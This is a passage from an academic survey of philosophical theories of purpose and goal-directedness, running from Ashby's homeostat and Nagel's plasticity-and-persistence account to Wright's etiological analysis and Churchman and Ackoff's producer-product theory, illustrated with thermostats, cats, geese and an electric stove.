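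The contrast between stopping and dying is less sharp than Jonas needed it to be. Tardigrades, which are tiny animals, can dry out almost completely, stop nearly all activity and revive when they get wet. Some human embryos develop into healthy children after being frozen for years. These organisms do not have to stay active at every moment. It would be more accurate to say that organisms normally decay unless they are active, and that most cannot be restarted once they have decayed. An observer can check both claims. It is much harder to check whether a creature minds decaying, and Jonas had no behavioural test for that.

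### Ashby's essential variables

The best cybernetic answer to Jonas came from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist. He used the term "essential variables" for variables such as body temperature, which must stay within certain limits for an animal to survive. An animal usually keeps them within these limits by ordinary feedback, but if this fails, a second feedback changes how the animal responds. Ashby called a system with both feedbacks ultrastable.

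Suppose the machine with *k* set at 2.5, whose error swung from 8 to −27 in three steps, picks a new value of *k* at random whenever the error passes 20 in either direction. If it picks 0.5 when the error reaches −27, the error shrinks to −13.5, −6.75, −3.4 and so on. If it picks another bad value, the error will sooner or later pass the limit again, and the machine will pick again. In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, which worked on this principle. It had four connected units, each with a switch that moved to another of 25 settings when the unit went beyond its limits. The four switches had 390,625 possible combinations of settings, and the homeostat searched through these blindly until it found a stable one.

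In this case an observer can find the limit from outside, without anyone saying what the machine is for, by pushing the system harder and noting when its way of correcting errors changes. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, uses this to defend cybernetics against a newer version of Jonas's complaint. In 2006 the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno, following Jonas, criticised the 1943 essay for reducing purpose to outward behaviour and feedback. They demanded norms that arise within the system, so that it could do well or badly by its own standard. Šekrst replies that Ashby had already met this demand, because an essential variable belongs to the system, and the system reorganises itself when that variable goes outside its limits.

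The reply works if a norm is just a limit whose breach triggers reorganisation, as Šekrst defines it. But a large part of the complaint was about where such limits come from, which she deliberately leaves open. Ashby chose the homeostat's limits and could have chosen others, and a unit that stayed beyond them would not have been harmed. As Šekrst notes, Ashby also held that the line between an organism and its environment is partly conceptual and to that extent arbitrary. That makes it harder to use his theory to show that a norm is internal.

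The answer is stronger for a computer chip that controls its own cooling fan and would burn out without it. The chip destroys itself if it regulates its temperature badly, so the temperature limit is not just a number that somebody chose. The chip has something at stake in at least one sense that Jonas cared about. But it plays no part in making itself. A factory produced the chip, the fan and the wires, and somebody else has to replace them when they wear out.

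### Systems that produce their own parts

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make this the central requirement. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so stability alone cannot identify an agent. They look instead at constraints, the parts of a system that channel what happens in it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up by it. Other processes in the cell make and replace its enzymes, and those processes in turn depend on enzymes. They call this closure to efficient causation, after Aristotle's efficient cause. A thermostat has a feedback loop but not closure, since nothing in the loop makes its metal strip. A candle flame maintains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not make its wick.

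Closure also allows "purpose" to be defined without referring to an outside user. The final cause of a part is its contribution to maintaining the organisation that makes the part possible. In this sense, an enzyme's purpose is to help maintain the cell it belongs to, unlike a thermostat, which serves a householder.

In López-Díaz and Gershenson's theory, closure alone is not enough for agency. They separate four conditions that other writers often conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates its own constraints while taking in matter and energy. It is goal-directed if it maintains itself in ways that favour its survival. It is an agent if it also adjusts its interactions with its environment in advance of what may happen. Some systems can also change the range of things they can do, which López-Díaz and Gershenson call open-endedness. Parts of a living system act, decay and get replaced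 at different speeds, so traces of the past can influence what it does before a disturbance has fully developed. Anticipation, as they define it, therefore requires no future cause or separate forecasting device.

Much of this can be observed, though seldom by watching behaviour alone. In the late 1930s the biochemist Rudolf Schoenheimer fed adult rats amino acids marked with heavy nitrogen. Much of the nitrogen soon turned up in the rats' body proteins, although they were not growing, which showed that an adult body continually rebuilds its own material. A biologist can also damage a part and see whether the organism restores it. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a diagram of closure is only a proposal about causal roles, and that intervention and evidence about materials and timing are needed to show whether a real system fills them. They present their list of observable signs of agency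 as provisional.

Anticipation is harder to establish. Šekrst reports that networks of fungal threads regrow towards places where they earlier found food, even after the networks have been moved. This shows that the past has a lasting effect on their growth. A branch bent by the wind also shows a lasting effect of the past, but Šekrst does not count it as memory because the bend does not help keep the tree alive. An observer would need evidence that the regrowth generally helps the fungus find food, not just that it repeats an old direction, to count it as anticipation.

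The requirement is not restricted to living matter. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a synthetic system could count as an agent if it had comparable closure, norms and anticipation, and that present machines mostly lack these. They also exclude viruses considered apart from their hosts, since a virus relies on a cell to make its parts. A torpedo that made and replaced all its own components would come much closer to qualifying. But it might still follow a decoy, and an observer who had confirmed every detail of its self-production would not yet know whether it was seeking ships or noise.

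Self-maintenance is also a poor guide to some animal behaviour. Pacific salmon stop eating when they enter fresh water, swim upriver, spawn and die. Their behaviour is clearly directed to an end other than their own survival. A defender of closure can say that spawning maintains the lineage, but then the lineage, rather than the fish, seems to be the system that has the purpose.

Nahas's broader account suits the salmon better. He calls any theory an "artifact model" if it applies a single conception of intrinsic purpose to both organisms and machines. He has in mind the 1943 essay and the work of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who in 1974 declared the problem of teleology solved. Mayr attributed the goal-directedness of organisms to a genetic program produced by natural selection over many generations. Nahas objects that such theories leave out the agent, because a goal must belong to somebody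 or something, and we cannot tell whose it is from a feedback loop or a program.

Nahas proposes that agents are systems that pursue a particular way of life. A salmon's feeding, migration and spawning fit together over its whole life cycle, and each makes sense as part of living as a salmon. Nahas thinks theories based on closure explain well how such a creature is physically possible but allow too narrow a range of ends. He thinks the rival ecological account of agency, on which he builds, describes those ends more fully but risks leaving it unclear which systems have them.

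His proposal has some of the same risk. A naturalist can observe whether a creature's activities fit together, over months or years rather than the few seconds a torpedo takes to turn. But a robot lawnmower's activities fit together too. It cuts the grass, avoids the flower beds, comes in when it rains and returns to its dock before its battery runs out. Nahas would say that they fit together because its makers wanted a tidy lawn. The naturalist couldn't learn that by watching the lawnmower and would have to ask where it came from.

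## 1950 to 1977: purpose as a pattern of compensation for change

From the 1940s onwards, several theorists tried to define goal-directedness by how a system's behaviour would have differed if conditions had been different. For example, moving a flower bed can show whether a robot mower detects the bed's edge or follows a fixed track, which a single mown lawn can't. The theorists avoided specifying a mechanism, so their definitions could cover systems that work without the negative feedback that the 1943 definition relied on. The definitions also applied regardless of who had built the system or what it was made of.

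### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

A hunter firing at a passing pheasant has to aim ahead of it because the shot takes a moment to arrive. Gerd Sommerhoff analysed such cases in *Analytical Biology* (1950). *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) restated his analysis using set theory, with the hunter as its example.

Suppose the bird may swerve left, fly straight on or swerve right. By the time the shot arrives, it will be three metres to the left of its original line, on that line, or three metres to the right. Call the bird's choice *d*, its later position *s* and the hunter's aim *r*. The hunter sees the bird begin to turn, so *d* affects both *r* and *s*. He counts as a good regulator if

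for every *d* in the range, *ψ*(*ρ*(*d*), *φ*(*d*)) is in *G*.

Here *φ* gives the bird's position for each choice, *ρ* gives the aim, *ψ* gives the result of combining the two, and *G* is the set of results in which the shot hits the bird. Sommerhoff also required that a different *d* would have changed both the aim and the position, and that a mismatched pair, such as aiming left when the bird goes right, would have missed. If all these conditions hold, the aim is "directively correlated" with the bird's position with respect to the hit. He called *d* the coenetic variable, from a Greek word for "common", because it is a common cause of the aim and the bird's position.

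These requirements exclude some successes that only look purposeful. A gun clamped to point at a gap in the trees hits every time if every bird happens to fly through the gap, but its aim would have been the same if a bird had flown elsewhere. A gun that scattered shot over the whole sky would also hit every time, but its aim would make no difference.

Directive correlation does not require a future cause, since the bird turns before the hunter aims and the hunter aims before the shot lands. It does not require feedback during the action either, because the hunter cannot correct the shot once he has fired, just as a frog cannot correct its strike at a fly.

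Conant and Ashby argued that regulation by error is the inferior kind, because an error must occur before anything can correct it. A cow's brain contains a centre that makes the muscles and liver produce more heat when the blood cools. But if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and blows icy air past the cow, the temperature there rises without falling first, because the skin detects the cold and the cow starts to compensate before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby therefore considered the centre that responds to error only a reserve.

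A spectator cannot observe a directive correlation by watching the hunter hit one pheasant, because the definition also covers turns the bird could have made but didn't. Watching him shoot at twenty birds would provide better evidence. The spectator would still have to decide which possible turns count, since even a good marksman will miss a bird that swerves sharply enough.

### Plasticity and persistence

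Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, proposed a simpler definition in 1947 and developed it in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). The chain of events that follows from a system's starting state depends on the surrounding conditions. Braithwaite called behaviour plastic if more than one set of conditions would lead from the same starting state to the goal. For example, if a woman has got to her office through snow, a rail strike and a burst water main, her colleagues can predict that she will get there tomorrow without knowing how she will travel, provided conditions are no worse than those she has coped with before. Braithwaite thought teleological explanations were most valuable in such cases, where people know from experience what a system can cope with but not the causal laws behind it.

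A definition that does not specify the mechanism may allow strange mechanisms. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj uses Braithwaite's plasticity to define a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would say does not exist.

Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version of this approach in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures published in 1977. He identified goal-directed behaviour by its plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal from different starting points or by different routes, as the rat did when it swam through the flooded maze. It is persistent if the system adjusts to internal or external changes that would otherwise keep it from the goal.

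Body temperature illustrates Nagel's account. Suppose a resting person weighing 70 kilograms produces 100 watts of heat and loses 100 watts, so that her temperature stays at about 37 °C. A cold wind then raises the loss to 170 watts. If nothing else changed, she would cool by roughly one degree an hour. Nagel called such a change a primary variation, meaning one that would take the system out of its goal state if its other variables stayed the same. But the blood vessels in her skin narrow, which reduces the loss, and shivering makes her muscles produce more heat. If these responses together make up the 70 watts, her temperature stays steady. For Nagel, a system is goal-directed towards a state if its parts compensate in this way for a range of primary variations.

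The same test can be applied to the thermostat and to the marble in its bowl:

| | Marble | Thermostat | Body temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | At the lowest point | Room at about 20 °C | Body at about 37 °C |
| Disturbance | A push | An open window | A cold wind |
| Compensation | A pull back down the slope | Longer heating | Shivering, narrower blood vessels |
| Plastic? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
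| Persistent? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The marble also passes this test, as do pendulums, stretched springs and many other things that settle into some state and return to it after a disturbance. The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel accepted that if all of them counted as goal-directed, the concept would no longer distinguish anything.

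Bedau thinks absurd results follow if the thermostat differs from the marble only because somebody cares about the temperature of the room. On that view, which concedes Richard Taylor's suspicion that people put the goals into the machines, there would have been no goal-directed systems before there were people, and creatures that nobody ever discovers would have no goals. A marble would also become goal-directed if somebody cared very much about its return to the bottom of a bowl.

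### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel added a condition that Sommerhoff had also used. As Garson summarises it in *Function and Teleology*, someone must be able to manipulate each controlling variable independently of the others. A marble in a bowl fails this condition because its position, which is the disturbance, determines the force that corrects it. If a 5-gram marble is one centimetre to the side of the lowest point in a bowl that curves with a radius of ten centimetres, gravity pulls it along the slope with a force of about 0.005 newtons. At two centimetres the force is about 0.01 newtons, and in that bowl nobody can give the marble the smaller force at that distance.

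By contrast, no law of physics prevents a heater from running in a room at 30 degrees or staying off in one at 5. Either can happen if someone cuts the wire to the thermostat. The body's heat production can also fail to match its heat loss. Patients under general anaesthesia who have had muscle relaxants cannot shiver, and they often cool down in a chilly operating theatre. So the condition seems to separate the marble from the thermostat and the body.

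However, the variables are independent only when the system is not working. While the thermostat is connected, the room's temperature determines whether the heater runs, except in the small gap between its switching points. Andrew Woodfield pressed this objection in 1976, and in 1977 Nagel revised the condition to require that the disturbance and the compensation be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, which has two weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The connection between them comes from how the engine was put together, not from laws of nature alone.

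Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble. If someone smashes the bowl or slices off its sides, pushing the marble away no longer produces a force that brings it back. That balance depended on the structure of the bowl as well as on the law of gravity.

A defender of Nagel could point out that the governor and the engine can both keep running after someone disconnects them, so each variable goes on taking values of its own. Breaking the bowl leaves no separate device whose behaviour is now independent of the marble's. This is a reasonable way to exclude the marble, but it doesn't exclude every similar case. Suppose two water tanks are joined by a pipe with a tap. With the tap closed, any level in one tank is compatible with any level in the other. With the tap open, the levels become equal from any starting point, and they become equal again if someone pours a bucket of water into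 either tank. The system has plasticity and persistence, and the tanks are easy to disconnect, but hardly anyone would say that they are trying to keep their levels the same.

Bedau also considers several other readings of the condition. If it requires at least two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets it, since gravity acts on the bob while air temperature changes the band's length. If it requires two independent forces that restore the goal state, a steel pendulum swinging above a magnet meets it, because gravity and the magnet both pull it back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude one of Nagel's own examples, in which the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, together keeping the blood at about 90 per cent water. Each responds only to the state of the blood, so they are no more coordinated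 than gravity and the magnet.

The last reading Bedau considers requires the connection between disturbance and compensation to be complex and indirect. His counterexample is a pendulum in a sealed chamber, whose rubber band warms and cools with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connections could be made as complex and indirect as anyone liked without giving the pendulum a goal.

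These examples are strong evidence against any definition that relies on counting variables or measuring complexity, but weaker evidence against definitions that specify a mechanism. Garson remarks that it is hard to exclude the marble and the pendulum without specifying a mechanism, such as negative feedback. Even Nagel's condition requires the observer to do more than watch behaviour, since somebody has to find the wire and cut it.

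### A cat at an empty mousehole

The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further difficulties in 1959 that excluding the marble would not resolve. A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, waiting for a mouse, but the mouse has died and the hole is empty. Under the 1943 definition, the cat's goal is to reach a definite relation to some object, but here there is no object to reach and no signal from a mouse to guide the cat. Yet the cat's behaviour is as purposeful as it would be if the mouse were alive.

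Braithwaite's definition does better at first, because it does not require the cat to succeed under the actual conditions. It is enough that she would catch a mouse under various other conditions, including some in which a mouse comes out. But this leads to Scheffler's second difficulty, that the same behaviour fits several goals. There are also various possible conditions in which somebody sees the cat waiting and gives her cream. If she has the goal of catching a mouse because she would catch one under some conditions, it is hard to see why she does not also have the goal of getting cream.

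A definition that considers only what actually happens leaves the cat without a goal, while one that considers everything that could happen gives her far too many. To avoid both problems, we would have to say which possibilities matter. The obvious choice is those that bear on what the cat is trying to do, but that would make the definition circular.

An observer can still rule out some possible goals by moving the cream across the room to see whether the cat leaves the hole, or by playing scratching sounds behind a different wall to see whether she goes there. Each trial separates two goals that fitted her behaviour equally well, just as a decoy separates a torpedo's possible goals. But no rearrangement of the room can separate landing on a mouse from pushing aside the air above it, because every adjustment that leads to one leads to the other. Nobody thinks the cat is hunting air, but plasticity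 and persistence do not explain why the mouse is her goal and the displaced air is not.

According to Garson, some philosophers added an internal representation to address the problem of goals that are never reached. On this view, the cat's behaviour is goal-directed because something inside her represents a caught mouse and governs what she does. This covers the case of the empty hole, and it may exclude the air. But it requires an explanation of what makes a state of the cat's brain represent a mouse. Several accounts of representation appeal to the function of the brain state, so anyone who used them to explain functions by goals would be reasoning in a circle.

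### Bedau's argument from value

Bedau concludes that behaviour is goal-directed only if it has some suitable connection with value. A woodpecker benefits from hunting for grubs, and the people who use an engine benefit when a governor steadies it, but a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl need not be good for anyone or anything. He thinks no further condition on the marble's variables could supply the missing connection.

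Bedau supports this by changing the marble's circumstances but not its motion. In one example, an animal keeps its balance using an organ shaped like a marble in a bowl, in which the marble rolls as the animal tilts. In another, people put a bowl with a marble in it on a surface to measure how steady the surface is. In both cases the marble now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system. He argues that the added complexity cannot explain this, because a solar system can also contain simple equilibrium systems, and neither the solar system nor the systems within it have goals.

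"Good for" has a restricted meaning here. Water is good for a plant because the plant can be better or worse off, whatever anyone else wants. The whirlpool in an emptying bath also needs a supply of water to keep going, but Bedau says the water is not good for it, because a whirlpool has no interests. He expects the complaint that values are not facts about nature, and replies that the value in question is not moral. A botanist can investigate whether a plant is flourishing, and few people think the answer is a matter of taste.

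Bedau's thought experiment is less decisive than it looks, because adding a beneficiary also adds an animal or a person, which already has goals. The solar system has neither goals nor interests, so it cannot show whether having goals matters. Nagel could therefore say that the marble has acquired a function because it contributes to the goal of a larger system. The animal aims to stay upright, and the organ helps it do so. This explains the difference without mentioning value, but Nagel would still have to say what gives the animal its goal, and the equilibrium problem would arise again for the animal.

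Behaviour can also seem directed to an end without doing anyone any good. A greylag goose that finds an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck and rolls it back, moving her bill from side to side to keep it on course. She may do the same with a ball, although getting it into the nest benefits neither her nor the ball. Bedau allows in a note that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value if a suitable person believed or intended it to be, but this covers artefacts and human plans, not the goose. He might say instead that rolling things into the nest usually does her good. Garson reports a well-known difficulty with such appeals to what usually happens, which is that sperm are for fertilising eggs even though almost none of them do so.

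The converse problem is that some benefits are accidental. The sound of a heartbeat can alert a doctor to a disease and so save the patient's life, but it would be odd to say that hearts thump in order to be heard by doctors. This does not refute Bedau, who offers value only as a necessary condition, but something else is needed to exclude accidental benefits. For the goose, the most natural suggestion is that she rolls the ball because rolling eggs back benefited earlier geese.

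### Taylor, Wright and the meaning of "because"

Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher unrelated to Richard Taylor, had already moved in this direction in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He proposed that behaviour is directed to an end if it occurs because the end requires it. Suppose a gate is shut, and a dog can reach its food only by going round by the barn. This is already a fact about the yard before the dog moves. If facts of this kind regularly determine what the dog does, its behaviour is purposive, and the explanation refers to the present situation rather than to a future meal.

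"Requires" is too strong for many cases. The woman who turns on a lamp at dusk in order to see could have lit a candle, so seeing did not require the lamp. Larry Wright, an American philosopher, replaced the word in articles from 1972 onwards and in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). According to his formula, a system *S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
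2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The second clause matters most, and Wright meant "because" in its ordinary causal sense. The marble satisfies only the first clause. Rolling down the slope tends to bring it to the bottom of the bowl, but that isn't why it rolls. It would still roll if the slope led off the edge of a table. The water tanks fail for a similar reason. A thermostat satisfies both clauses, though indirectly, since someone wired it to switch the heater on in the cold because doing so warms the room.

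It may seem that the second clause brings back the future cause, because the cat crouches before she catches anything. The answer is that the tendency belongs to a *kind* of behaviour, which has a past. A young cat crouches by a hole, perhaps by chance, and catches a mouse. Eating the mouse changes her, so that she becomes more likely to crouch by holes. When she crouches by another hole a month later, she does so partly because crouching has led to mice. Each cause comes before its effect:

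early crouching → a mouse → a change in the cat → later crouching.

Natural selection produces the same pattern over generations. Geese that rolled back stray eggs left more offspring than geese that did not, and the offspring inherited the tendency. Wright used the term "consequence-etiology" for a causal history like this, in which a thing's consequences help to explain why it is there.

Wright's formula handles both of Scheffler's difficulties. The cat crouches by a hole that is empty today because crouching by holes still tends to produce mice. Cream is not her goal, because cream never helped cause her crouching. Moving the air is not her goal either. Every successful pounce has moved some air, but she would have kept pouncing if the mice had fed her and the air had stayed still. Since 2022, computer scientists have worked on causal definitions of agency that resemble Wright's.

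Biologists had wanted a justification like this for talking about ends. Colin Pittendrigh complained in 1958 that his colleagues would say that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay them. He coined the word "teleonomic" for systems directed to ends, so that biologists could describe them without seeming to believe in final causes. Ernst Mayr later restricted the term to processes controlled by a program, which he defined as coded or prearranged information that leads a process towards a given end. As Garson points out, this definition still contains the idea of being led towards an end. Wright's formula is at least an attempt to explain that idea.

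But something can satisfy the formula without having a purpose. Garson discusses a stick in a stream that is pinned against a rock by backwash that the stick itself creates. The stick stays there because being pinned tends to produce the backwash, but it is not there for the sake of the backwash. Bedau explains this by saying that the backwash is no good to anything. He has considered combining the two accounts, so that a trait has a function if its past benefits help to explain why it persists. He did not fully endorse the combination, because the goodness of a benefit seems to add nothing to the explanation. For example, early geese left more goslings because their eggs survived, whether or not we add that survival was good for them.

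A different dispute concerned operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which a rat presses a lever more often when pressing produces food. In 1976 the philosopher Jon Ringen argued that some behaviour learned this way is goal-directed, and in 1980 Douglas Porpora objected that Wright's analysis was ambiguous. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* (put online in 2022) defends Wright by arguing that the ambiguity lets his analysis handle counterexamples to Porpora's. It also finds that common-sense judgements about some of these counterexamples suggest that goals are closely connected to beliefs and desires, as Richard Taylor had maintained in 1950.

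Wright's wording matters if the experimenter disconnects the lever and the rat goes on pressing for a while. Pressing no longer tends to bring food, so a strict reading of the first clause implies that the pressing stops being for the sake of food as soon as the lever is disconnected. It seems more sensible to count the tendency pressing had to bring food while the rat was learning. If the rat gradually gives up, that is evidence that the food was helping to keep it pressing.

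That choice makes the past part of what purpose is. An observer who arrives after the training may see every movement the rat makes and still not know what it is pressing the lever for, or whether it is pressing for anything. Suppose some chemicals in the next room happened to assemble into an exact copy of the trained rat. The copy would press its lever in the same way and compensate for every obstacle just as well. But no earlier press would have brought it food, and it would have inherited no tendencies from ancestors, so on this reading of Wright its first press would have no purpose.

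## Before 1970: Singer, Churchman and Ackoff on causes that are necessary but not sufficient

Earlier in the twentieth century, Edgar A. Singer Jr., a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, had developed a view on which even the copied rat's first press could have a purpose. He identified an act's purpose by what acts of that kind usually bring about, so an observer could learn what the copy is pressing for by studying other rats that press levers. C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff built a theory of means and ends on Singer's work. Ing and Metcalf (2023), in *Reframing Systems Thinking for Systems Changes*, record that Churchman supervised Ackoff's doctorate in 1947 and that the two helped found operations research, which began with problems such as military logistics. Churchman and Ackoff's theory of means and ends relies on causes that are necessary but not sufficient for a later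 event.

### Singer's dinner invitation

Singer did not expect new facts to settle the dispute between mechanists and vitalists. In *Beyond Mechanism and Vitalism*, Singer (1934) observed that some issues have divided the best thinkers of every age, although neither side knew facts that the other ignored. In *Mechanism, Vitalism, Naturalism*, he traced the two schools back 2,000 years under changing names. He thought philosophers should ask how anyone could find out which side was right.

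*Mind as an Experimental Object* (Dennen, 2022) sets out the rules Singer published in 1930. A question of fact has meaning only if an experiment could help answer it. Observations must also fit a "mechanical image", which describes nature in terms of space, time and mass, and no observation can exclude every such image. Singer therefore treated purpose as a way of grouping things that mechanics also describes, since he could not look for it where mechanics fails. A sundial and a quartz watch have almost no mechanism in common, but people tell the time by both. Singer thought living things form such a group because they share the purpose of preserving themselves rather than a mechanism.

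An act has many results, and Singer took its purpose to be the "average common result" of many similar acts. When hens lay eggs, this result is another chicken, although not every egg produces one. By this definition, nobody can know the purpose of an act that happens only once. The result also depends a lot on which acts the observer includes. On a modern egg farm, the usual result of laying is that people eat the egg. An observer who excludes the farm because this isn't the purpose of laying has already assumed something about the purpose that the method is meant to find.

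Singer also tested purposes by changing the circumstances. He imagined meeting a friend who says he is walking to his club for dinner. Singer suggests a restaurant instead, and the friend agrees, so he was not set on the club and perhaps only wanted to dine well. Singer then proposes worse and worse places. If the friend accepts them all, he merely wanted to fill his stomach. If he drops dinner for an activity that has nothing in common with it, Singer concludes that the friend's will is weak.

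The friend's answer was honest but too specific. Singer counted such answers as evidence but did not treat them as certain. He compared a man reporting pain in his own leg to a companion reporting what is behind the man's head. Each is better placed than the other to make his report, but either can be wrong.

The friend's replies also fit a purpose that Singer did not test, since the friend may enjoy Singer's company and not care where they eat. Singer could test this by recommending a restaurant and declining to come, but only if he had thought of the possibility. He accepted that nobody will ever perform all the relevant experiments. In his view, a mind consists mostly of "virtual behavior", meaning what we would have reason to expect if someone performed those experiments.

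Singer's rules imply that if no possible experiment could separate two purposes, there is no fact about which is the real one. It would then be meaningless to ask whether a pouncing cat is after the mouse or the air above it. This avoids Scheffler's difficulty but is hard to accept, since most people think the question has an obvious answer.

### Producers

Singer called the causal relation he needed production. Churchman (1962), in *On Inquiring Systems*, an essay on how one might design scientific research as a system, states it using "time slices". A slice is the state of the world, or of a model of it, at one moment. Something *A* in slice *S*₀ is a producer of something *B* in slice *S*₁ if:

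1. *S*₀ comes before *S*₁,
2. *A* must occur in its region of *S*₀ if *B* occurs in its region of *S*₁, and
3. *A* and *B* are each only a part of their slices.

Condition 2 makes *A* necessary for *B*. An acorn, for example, is a producer of the oak that grows from it, although the oak also needs soil and water. Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, made this explicit by defining a producer as necessary but not sufficient for its product in a given environment and period. He called it a "probabilistic cause". Within that environment,

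P(*B* | no *A*) = 0 and P(*B* | *A*) < 1.

Condition 3 explains how such causes can exist in a deterministic world. In such a world, the whole of *S*₀ is sufficient for the whole of *S*₁. But a small part of *S*₀ seldom guarantees anything, because something elsewhere in the slice may interfere, such as a squirrel eating the acorn. A physicist who could describe whole slices would find sufficient causes, while a forester who follows acorns finds producers, and both can be right. Churchman's example is a running computer, which he regarded as virtually a system of cause and effect. An item in its memory may be necessary for a later result without determining it alone.

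It was less clear whether Singer had reduced purpose to physics. Churchman's *Singerian Inquiring Systems* (1970) describes how Singer arranged the sciences in a series, each adding something to the ones before. Mechanics adds mass, for example, and biology adds function and purpose. Churchman thought Singer was confused about whether these additions were new basic concepts or could be defined using earlier ones. Singer defined purpose and life in physical terms, yet Dennen reports that he denied that life could be defined mechanically. Both can be true if Singer meant that living things share no distinctive mechanism. Production is a relation between physical events, but a definition that uses it need not describe how any particular creature works.

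### Churchman's stove

Churchman explained the theory with an electric stove that has four knobs. The observer records the position of each knob, the temperature of each burner and whether the water in each pot is cool, warm, simmering or boiling. Things with the same recorded structure form a structural class, which Churchman called "morphological". Two knobs in the same position belong to the same class, and so do two burners with temperatures within, say, five degrees Fahrenheit of each other.

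Now one knob turns while everything else stays the same, and its burner soon changes temperature. The knob's position produced that temperature, because any other position would have led to a different one. Later the water boils, but some other positions would also have boiled it. Suppose the knob has settings from 1 to 10 and the water boils at any setting from 7 up. Settings 7, 8, 9 and 10 differ in structure but have a common product, so they make up a functional class.

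Churchman then adds a cook who can turn any knob to any position and can therefore produce every member of the functional class. Churchman calls the cook a purposive individual, the boiling water his purpose, and the set of things he can produce a teleological class. Jonas accused the cyberneticians of missing this distinction between serving a purpose, as the settings do, and having one, as the cook does.

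But being able to turn the knobs is not enough to give someone the purpose of boiling water. A toddler who can reach them can also turn them to any setting, but may have no interest in boiling water. All four settings also have other products in common, such as a warmer kitchen and a higher electricity bill, and nothing in the example so far explains why the cook's purpose is boiling water rather than raising the bill.

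### If 8 would do, 7 was not necessary

The functional class creates a problem for condition 2. If the water would also have boiled at 7, 9 or 10, setting 8 was not necessary for boiling, so by the strict definition it was not a producer of boiling.

Describing the product more exactly would make a single setting necessary, but it creates other problems. If the water boiled at 12:04 with the knob at 8 and would have boiled at 12:02 with the knob at 10, only setting 8 could have produced boiling at 12:04. But then the four settings no longer have a common product, and a slight draught from the window becomes a producer too. The producer could instead be the whole range of settings, since the knob did have to be at 7 or above. However, the cook has to pick one setting, and the theory was meant to describe his alternatives.

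Singer's solution was to relax the definition. If observers confirm that some items of a given structure have produced a certain product in a certain type of environment, and that others have not, then all items of that structure count as *potential* producers of it. A knob set to 8 is a potential producer of boiling water even during a power cut, and an acorn is a potential producer of an oak even if a squirrel eats it. Observers can also estimate the probability of production. If the water boiled within ten minutes in 12 of 20 trials at setting 7 and in 18 of 20 at setting 10, their estimates would be 0.6 and 0.9.

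This works well for comparing kinds of means, but it still assumes that some items *have produced* the product, so someone must be able to tell in a single case whether an item did so. The obvious test is whether the water would have boiled if the knob had not been at 8. With a cook in the kitchen it probably would have, because he would have turned the knob to 9. He is purposive because he has such alternatives, but having them also means that none of his means is necessary.

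The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a better treatment of single cases in 1965. The knob at 8, the current, a working burner and a full pot are together sufficient for the water to boil. This combination is not necessary, since the knob could have been at 9, but the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the knob's setting. For Mackie, a cause is typically insufficient alone but needed within a combination that is sufficient but not necessary. Singer could have accepted this, since his mechanical images allow for sufficient combinations, but under Mackie's account a producer no longer has to be necessary for its product.

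### Effectiveness and intentions

Churchman's full definition of a teleological class is more demanding than the stove suggests. Its members must have a common producer and a common set of potential products, and it must be possible to order them by how effective they are. The order depends on how probable each product is and how much weight it carries. Suppose the cook wants the water to boil within ten minutes but also wants to keep the stove clean. Multiplying each probability by the weight of that end, and adding the results, gives a score for each setting:

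| Setting | Chance of boiling in time | Chance of a clean stove | Score with weights 5 and 2 | Score with weights 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

Setting 10 is more effective for a cook in a hurry, and setting 7 for one who wants to keep the stove clean. Churchman insisted that the weights depend on some property of the individual, which he was willing to call "intentions", "utilities" or "values". This excludes the toddler, if she does not care what happens to the water. It could also exclude the electricity bill, since the cook presumably gives it no positive weight.

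But the account now depends mostly on the weights, which nobody can observe by looking at the stove. If the cook picks 10 over 7, then 0.9*a* + 0.4*b* is greater than 0.6*a* + 0.9*b*, where *a* is the weight of boiling in time and *b* the weight of a clean stove. It follows only that *a* is more than five-thirds of *b*. Even this assumes that the cook knows the probabilities, wants nothing else and picks the most effective setting. A cook who thought that setting 10 never boils over might pick it even if he cared more about a clean stove.

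Churchman and Ackoff took up the cybernetic account of purpose in "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics", published in *Social Forces* in October 1950, the same month as Richard Taylor's exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener. Walter Buckley reprinted the article directly after that exchange in a 1968 anthology, according to the references in Simon's *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976).

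Churchman's later definition differs from Rosenblueth and colleagues' 1943 definition mainly in requiring alternatives. It does not require feedback, so the cook can set the knob and leave the room. A homing torpedo has feedback, but whether it has alternatives is less clear. It can hold its rudder at many angles, each of which may help it reach a ship in some situation, but in any one situation the noise it detects determines the angle. Whether the torpedo qualifies therefore depends on whether "can produce" means "can in some circumstances" or "can in these circumstances", and the stove example does not show which is meant. Ackoff later chose the stricter reading and required a system to vary its means under the same conditions.

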